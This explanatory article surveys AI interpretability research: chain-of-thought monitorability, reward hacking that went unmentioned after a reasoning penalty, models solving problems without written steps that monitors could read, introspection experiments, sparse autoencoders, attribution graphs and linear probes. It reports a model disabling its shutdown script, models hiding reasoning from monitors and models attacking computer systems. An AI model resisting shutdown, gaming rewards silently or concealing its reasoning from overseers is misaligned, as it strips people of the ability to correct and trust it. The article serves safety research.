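g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) · (share of harmless cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases. *Monitoring Monitorability* found most of the leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that noise can dominate the results of tests that change a model's input, presumably because many changes hardly affect the answer, which leaves the monitor nothing to detect. They released a method for filtering out these cases.

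### When the model has to write it down

The strongest argument for reading a chain of thought comes from the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. The computation at one point in the text can use results from earlier points, but information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. A result that reaches the top layer can't return to the bottom for more processing unless the model writes it out as text and reads it back.

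Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. For example, if a network has 100 layers that can each do one step, and a problem takes 300 steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results at least twice. People or programs can check this text for signs of an intention to misbehave, though the paper calls this opportunity fragile.

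A model can follow a professor's opinion in very few steps, so it can do this without writing anything about the professor. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR tested hints that took more steps to use. When a hint was too hard to use without written steps, the model's written reasoning almost always showed it using the hint.

Chen and colleagues' models disclosed hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions, which seems to contradict this. But a harder question doesn't make the hint harder to follow, and it gives the model more reason to rely on the hint. For monitoring, what matters is the difficulty of the thing the model might leave out. A model needs a lot of written reasoning to plan a break-in to a company's network over several hours, but it needs none to defer to somebody's sister.

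A developer's monitor can learn more from a model's written reasoning than a user can. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A developer could choose a smaller model that reasons for longer over a larger one that reasons briefly, and would get similar ability and more readable reasoning but pay more for computing.

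In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe "just read the chain of thought" as one of the best safety techniques available. They say it works so well that researchers struggle to tell whether more elaborate methods improve on it.

Reading a model's reasoning can mislead. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first concluded from the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 that the model believed it was in a simulation, but later withdrew the claim. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Monitoring is more reliable when the reasoning can be checked against what the model did.

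### What a penalty did to the reasoning

If developers punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to change the writing and keep the behaviour. Google saw this happen by accident. In one of its training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.)

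Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

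If the 26% reflects a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled, but someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was going away.

Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change in the other run, but two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

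Even after the penalty, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts, a higher rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with planted hints. The two rates aren't really comparable, since finding a shortcut in a long task probably requires more reasoning than using a professor's opinion. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning informative should still avoid rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good. Users like reasoning that looks good, but a developer can show them a separate, polished summary and leave the original reasoning alone.

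### Solving harder problems without written steps

The argument about working memory also weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that the hardest problems a model can solve with no written steps would take a person about three minutes. That might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not to work out a long-term plan. The paper also found that this figure was growing exponentially and could reach 25 minutes by 2030.

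In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model it had previously tested reached about 6 minutes. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Redwood's forecast used different problems, so it is only loosely comparable, but the 6- and 40-minute figures come from the same set of tests. Both figures estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long the model "thinks", and they cover only mathematics. A model might do much worse at planning a series of actions without notes.

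OpenAI has also acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and told Axios that this was not intentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). The Information had reported that a new technique was partly responsible, which OpenAI disputes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) identifies the reported technique as a looped transformer, a network that passes text through some of its layers more than once. Such a model could carry out more steps before it had to write anything, which would raise the limit in the working-memory argument. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

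Models may come to need written reasoning less even without any special technique. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Pre-training lowers perplexity, so ordinary progress in pre-training makes written reasoning less necessary. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect.

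Models are also getting better at controlling what they write, but they still seem to have little control over their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, from March 2026, tested whether models could solve problems under a constraint, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such constraints 61.9% of the time in its final answers but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. The low rate in reasoning was reassuring, because a model that can't avoid a given word when it reasons probably can't hide its motives there either.

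AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at following instructions to leave something out of their stated reasoning, though they still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. All of these models were explicitly told to leave something out, so the tests don't measure how often models do this in normal use. Recent models also got past monitors that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

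It isn't clear what makes this control grow. The March study found that it decreased with more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's November study found that both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase it. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. AISI's paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

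Developers might be able to train the reasoning to be more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. Their measure is the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before reading the reasoning C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdict as a reward, so it doesn't train the model to get favorable verdicts. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less readable or less honest, and monitoring improved for all three.

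This is promising, but reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. Reasoning that ends with "so I'll tell her it's fine" removes all uncertainty about the chatbot's answer, even if it never mentions the sister. The researchers found that the reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the training did more than make the model state its answer in advance. Nobody has yet shown that the training works on a model as capable as Astra.

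### Do explanations on request predict the next answer?

An explanation that a model writes after answering can't have contributed to the answer, but it might still be accurate. The practical test is whether the explanation lets someone predict the model's answer to a changed question, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for language models. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both of the model's answers are right. The researchers measured

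precision = share of changed questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer

"Do Models Explain Themselves?" (Chen et al., 2023) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. It counts only questions for which the explanation implies an answer, and defines precision as the share of those implied answers that match what the model actually says. It also measures how varied the questions are, because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question isn't much use. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and those that people found more plausible were not more precise. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of might therefore not make them more accurate.

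In Hong and Roth's later study, GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by only two percentage points. Results for newer models are better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on about 7,000 changed questions, with other AI models making the predictions. It reports the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

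normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, compared with about 5% on the same scale for the people in Hong and Roth's study. The difference may come from better explanations, easier questions or predictors that use explanations better than people do, so a user shouldn't expect to gain as much. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were also badly misleading, and nothing in an explanation shows whether it is one of them.

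Rather than ask the chatbot to explain its answer, the woman with the blood pressure tablets would do better to start a new conversation and repeat her question without mentioning her sister. She can ask a few times, since answers vary. This is a small version of the planted-hint test. If the chatbot now says no, the remark about her sister affected its earlier answer, whatever explanation it gave. She still won't know which answer is right, but she will have a reason to ask someone else.

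### Can a model observe its own workings?

In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has access to information about itself that an outsider can't easily infer. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis.

A model can guess at its reasoning from the many explanations in its training text of why people and machines give the answers they do, and the guess may well be right. People do something similar. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

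To rule out guessing, a researcher needs to ask the model about a fact of its internal state that nobody could work out from the conversation. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted such facts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and, if so, what the thought was about.

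At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It usually failed to detect weaker injections and often became incoherent with stronger ones. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Injecting the pattern for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write about bread, so naming the concept is little evidence that the model noticed the injection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an unusual thought before it had written the word. He also asked questions to which the answer is obviously no, to check that injections didn't simply make the model say yes. Guessing can't easily explain the remaining successes. But the model failed in about 80% of trials even under the best conditions, so when it reports nothing unusual, that is very weak evidence that nothing unusual was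 there.

Another of Lindsey's experiments came closer to having a model explain a choice. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was a mistake. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason. It seems to have used its earlier internal state to judge whether the word was its own, which is a kind of introspection, but the reason it gave was still false.

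Lindsey warns that a model may invent details in such reports, even when it correctly reports that something was there. He could tell the accurate parts from the invented ones because he knew which concept he had injected. When a user asks a chatbot why it said yes to ibuprofen, nobody in the conversation knows what was happening inside the model, and checking the reply would require rerunning the model with changed inputs or examining its activations directly.

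## Reverse-engineering a model into features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what procedures a network carries out by studying its activations and parameters. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic compared this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Barez and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than the name, to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many of their units. This spreading is still the main difficulty, because the parts of a network may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

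### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information from earlier words to later ones, and a part with thousands of neurons. A neuron takes in many numbers and outputs one. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where its output is highest. This sometimes works. In the 2010s, researchers found neurons in small language models that kept track of brackets, quotation marks and the length of a line.

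More often the passages seemed to have nothing in common. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

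For several years, the leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, so features interfere with each other a little. This does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once, and a given sentence involves only a few of the things a model has learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reproduced the effect in tiny networks. The networks stored more features than they had room to store separately when features were rare in the training data, but kept only the most important ones when features were common.

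Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and three features:

- cats: (0.8, 0.6)
- cars: (0.8, −0.6)
- Dutch text: (−1, 0)

The numbers in brackets are the outputs of A and B when the feature has a strength of 1. At strength 5, a text about cats gives the activations (4, 3) and a text about cars gives (4, −3). Neuron A has the same value for both topics, so anyone who looks only at A would call it polysemantic. The two neurons together easily distinguish the topics.

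### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form it has two steps and a training target:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i

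Here x is the list of activations from the model, and f is a longer list of feature strengths. W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b_e and b_d are lists of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder's output x̂ is a reconstruction of x, and each column of W_d is the pattern for one feature.

The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Training lowers the average loss over a very large number of activations, which favours accurate rebuilding with few active features. Researchers usually fix the length of each pattern in W_d at 1, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the patterns huge.

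With the three features above, let the encoder and the decoder both use the true patterns, and let every constant in b_e be −1.5, every constant in b_d be 0, and λ be 0.5. For the text about cats, x is (4, 3), and the encoder computes

- cats: 0.8 · 4 + 0.6 · 3 − 1.5 = 3.5
- cars: 0.8 · 4 − 0.6 · 3 − 1.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0
- Dutch: −1 · 4 + 0 · 3 − 1.5 = −5.5, which becomes 0

Only the cat feature is active. The decoder returns 3.5 · (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 2.1), so the squared error is 1.2² + 0.9² = 2.25. The penalty is 0.5 · 3.5 = 1.75, and the loss is 4.

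Without the constant of −1.5, the cat feature would have its correct strength of 5, but the car feature would also come out at 1.4 even though the text mentions no cars. The loss would then be 5.16, so training favours the version with the constant. However, the constant makes the autoencoder underestimate the cat feature, a fault that later designs reduce.

The example also shows how the method can fail. A Dutch text about cats, with both features at strength 5, gives the activations (4, 3) + (−5, 0) = (−1, 3). The encoder computes −0.5 for cats and −0.5 for Dutch, so it detects neither feature. A large network has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep features apart, but the method still depends on few features being active together.

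In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations.

The dictionary also depends partly on how researchers build it. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never become active, and others are duplicates. A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, and training that starts from different random numbers can produce different features. A narrow feature can also "absorb" part of a broad one, so the broad feature has exceptions that someone relying on its name would not expect. For instance, a feature that seems to mark words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a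 separate feature for "short" already covers it.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

The autoencoder finds features without naming them, so a person or another AI model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and proposes a name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". The name is a hypothesis with two testable parts.

Researchers who name a feature are claiming, in part, that the name predicts when the feature will be active. To check this, they use the name to predict how strongly the feature will be active on new passages, then compare the predictions with its real strength. They need to include passages that activate the feature only weakly, since the strongest examples are usually the ones that suggested the name.

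The other is that the feature does what the name suggests. A feature can be active whenever a text mentions the bridge without having any effect on the answer. Researchers therefore change its strength while the model is running:

new x = x + (new strength − old strength) · d

Here d is the feature's pattern in the decoder. In the small example, turning the cat feature off and the car feature on at 3.5 changes the activations from (4, 3) to (4, −1.2). If the names are right, the model should start writing about cars. The change is incomplete because the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild, (1.2, 0.9), still points towards cats. This also happens in real models and makes failed interventions hard to interpret.

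When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the feature never reaches such values without intervention. Smaller changes to the feature are more informative about that role.

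### From features to circuits

To explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected features that together carry out a computation. A list of active features isn't enough, because it leaves out how they work together. The best-known method for finding circuits appeared in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on Anthropic's interpretability research website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

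The method uses a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder usually takes the numbers that enter a layer's neurons and learns to reproduce the numbers that come out, so it can replace the neurons (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). Anthropic replaced the neurons of every layer with transcoders and called the result a replacement model. It does approximately the same work as the original, but through features that people can try to name.

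For a single prompt, the researchers then build an attribution graph. They run the original model and record where it directed its attention. They hold the attention fixed and add a correction, called an error term, wherever the transcoders' output differs from that of the real neurons. With everything else fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = strength of s · weight from s to t

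For example, if the "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its weight on the "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to "Texas". The graph shows these contributions as arrows. There are far too many to read, so a program removes the weak ones and the researchers group similar features under one label.

In one published example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin or had worked out the state first.

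In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model likely to name a capital city. These and the Texas features together activate features for saying "Austin". A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

To test this route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in California features recorded on a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they put in features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". When they left the Texas features in place and suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model tended to answer "Texas". These results are hard to explain if the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, and they show that the model uses the same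 mechanism for many places.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. The researchers also decided what counted as satisfying, so another team with higher standards might report a lower share.

Even a satisfying graph is incomplete. Without the error terms, the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The error terms correct the output so that it always matches, but nobody knows what they represent. The researchers wrote that their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words for one answer.

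The graphs don't explain attention either. They start from the fact that the model looked back at "Dallas" but don't show why it did. Others have tried to explain this step. nuppal describes replacing both parts of attention in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with transcoders. One kind reproduces the calculation that decides which earlier words to look at, and another reproduces what the model copies from them.

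*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out in 2024 that researchers usually report the damage from what an autoencoder misses in a way that makes it look small. The standard measure is the loss in predicting the next word, which is already low in a good model, so even a slight increase can undo a lot of training. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but said that the conversion into computing power is difficult and that an autoencoder might be useful even with such errors.

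### Simpler methods on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether imperfect sparse autoencoders could still be useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from the activations.

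The team expected the autoencoder to help with unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up an accidental quirk of its training examples. But the linear probe did better and took little compute. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They looked for difficult conditions in which an autoencoder's features might help a classifier, and found no consistent advantage. Autoencoders seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team added that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately but are not correspondingly better at such tasks. Much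 of the field's earlier progress had consisted of improvements in reconstruction accuracy.

The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Both also compare the methods on tasks that suit a probe. Someone who trains a probe for harmful intent has already decided what to look for and collected examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may turn up something nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out other uses.

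Some evidence supports that advantage. Researchers have used autoencoders to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and that a model was planning ahead. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three teams succeeded, using the autoencoder among other tools. But they could also search the training data, which the unsuccessful team could not, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed.

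### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for the problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

One reason was the team's own work on autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them more accurate and less complex, but nobody could say how accurate an autoencoder had to be or what a given improvement was good for. The team thinks it learned far more once it tested them on practical tasks. It still considers autoencoders powerful for discovery, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends collecting a dataset of examples instead.

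The team's motivating example was an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. The researchers got this result without a full account of the mechanism, and autoencoder features worked no better than simpler steering methods.

In another case, the simplest method required no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind researchers read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. A developer, or a customer who wrote their own instructions, could fix the problem with one sentence.

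A year later Anthropic, the laboratory that developed attribution graphs, described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them down into components. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science by studying how models think at other levels of description.

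DeepMind's reason was disappointment with a method, whereas Lindsey mostly describes new demands on his team. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability may not yet be able to meet these demands. In Anthropic's own investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, the evidence from activations was weak and inconclusive.

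### The case for continuing the ambitious programme

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on DeepMind's post that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. If researchers support only projects with a clear route to a practical result within a few years, they may never make such discoveries. The DeepMind team had already granted in the post that this might be true and that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. Neither side can measure the value of future discoveries, so the disagreement is partly a matter of temperament.

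*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues more specifically that when researchers must beat simple methods on a practical task, the projects that survive are those that raise the score, whether or not they explain anything. A field could in principle judge understanding and practical results separately, but the post argues that the practical measure takes over. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It credits the pragmatists with tying their work to actual behaviour, but holds that both camps miss something.

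Targeted methods can't answer some questions. A probe for deception can find deception that resembles its training examples, but an auditor may want to know that a model has no hidden aims of any kind, including ones nobody has thought of. To rule those out by examining the model's internals, the auditor would need an account of nearly the whole network. Attribution graphs are nowhere near providing one, and a safety decision can't wait until they do. That is more a reason to do targeted work now than a reason to think such an account is impossible.

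### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the larger goal is easier than it had looked. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal 26,000-word essay, he claims that he and others misread it. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

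Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied these problems. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. In the new version, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

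Under the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should have to pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and didn't see this. The smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This result supports his explanation over superposition, at least for one family of image models.

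Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. He argues that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. In another well-known case, from 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published example.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of language-model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Better tools and newer models each account for part of the difference.

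The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalisation. The progression makes sense if one can watch it happen during training. Without that history, a determined reader could probably connect almost any two things through a chain of associations, so a plausible story about a neuron isn't enough to show that it has one job. Cammarata himself says the percentage changes with the chosen thresholds and shouldn't be given much weight.

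In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behavior. Given a description, a second AI model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also simulated the neuron's output word by word. When the researchers replaced the real neuron with this simulation, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

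Random text is an easy comparison because hardly any of it resembles what the neuron responds to. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder. The simulation is more demanding, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that weaker ones matter little, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small rise in loss can hide a larger drop in ability.

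They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The rare role matters little to a developer who wants to know what a neuron mostly does, but it would matter more to an auditor looking for behaviour that appears once in a hundred thousand uses.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay than many readers online. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their replies, which MIT Technology Review reported. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Potts has also defended the field against its critics, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01%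 of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible. Someone could know what every neuron in a network does and still not know why the network gave a particular answer, because the answer also depends on attention and on how millions of neurons combine. Cammarata concedes that the importance of combinations is an open question and says that his findings are not a full solution. The companion paper, which appeared after these replies, partly answers Potts's objection because the claims about neurons now rest on more than a hunch, but it does little to answer Hilton's.

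It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to the systems most people use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't test the techniques on laboratories' private models, though at least some of the work probably transfers. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is unlikely to be an obstacle.

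### How to judge an explanation

Much of this disagreement exists because researchers have no common standard for a good mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues propose a standard with five dimensions, which the University of Oxford's announcement of the survey describes in plain terms. The table applies these dimensions to the Dallas example.

| Question | The graph for Dallas and Austin |
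| --- | --- |
| How accurately does it identify the processes behind the behaviour? | Fairly well for the main route, since changing the Texas features changed the answer as expected |
| How completely does it explain the behaviour? | Poorly, because it takes attention as given and contains error terms |
| Do the findings stay consistent? | The route works for other places, but a different set of transcoders might divide it up differently |
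| Can tests verify it? | Yes, because it predicts what should happen after a specific change |
| How easily can people understand it? | Easily in the simplified version, after researchers have grouped and labelled the features |

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, simplifying the graph makes it easier to understand but less complete. A reader who sees only the simplified graph may trust it more than the evidence justifies.

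Researchers can check the first four without asking anyone outside the field, but the fifth has to be tested with readers. At least one large study has tested people who weren't specialists. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses from online participants about 767 units in nine image models. The task was a simulatability test for one small part of a network. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more.

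People could often do it, but none of the newer models was easier for them than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). That seems to conflict with Cammarata's claim that ordinary improvements in design have made networks more readable. However, the nine models didn't include his retrained version. The participants also had only a handful of pictures to go on, while he had months and much better tools, so he may understand neurons that nearly everyone else would find obscure.

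The test also covered only single units. A test of a circuit in a language model could show people the Dallas graph and ask them to predict the model's answer about Oakland, or its answer if the Texas features were missing. Most people would probably get Oakland right without the graph, because they know the capital of California. A useful test would need questions where the mechanism produces an answer people don't expect, and would compare people who had seen the graph with people who hadn't.

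## Reading a model's internal state with probes and translations into words

Tracing a circuit takes hours and rarely accounts for everything a model did, but many practical questions don't require it. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may only want to know whether the current request is part of a cyberattack. A probe gives a number for one such question, and newer tools translate part of a model's activations into words, though neither shows how the model computed its answer.

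### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns the probability that some property is present. Its designers choose the property in advance. For an input of n tokens, the simplest version computes

score = (1/n) · Σ (w · x_j) + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here x_j is the list of activations at token j, usually from a middle layer. The probe has a list of weights w of the same length and a constant b. The product w · x_j is the sum of each weight times its matching activation.

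Suppose each token has only two activations, w is (2, −1), and b is −3. For a two-token prompt with activations (3, 1) and (2, 0), the dot products with w are 5 and 4, which average 4.5. Adding b gives a score of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%.

To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b to lower the average of

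loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

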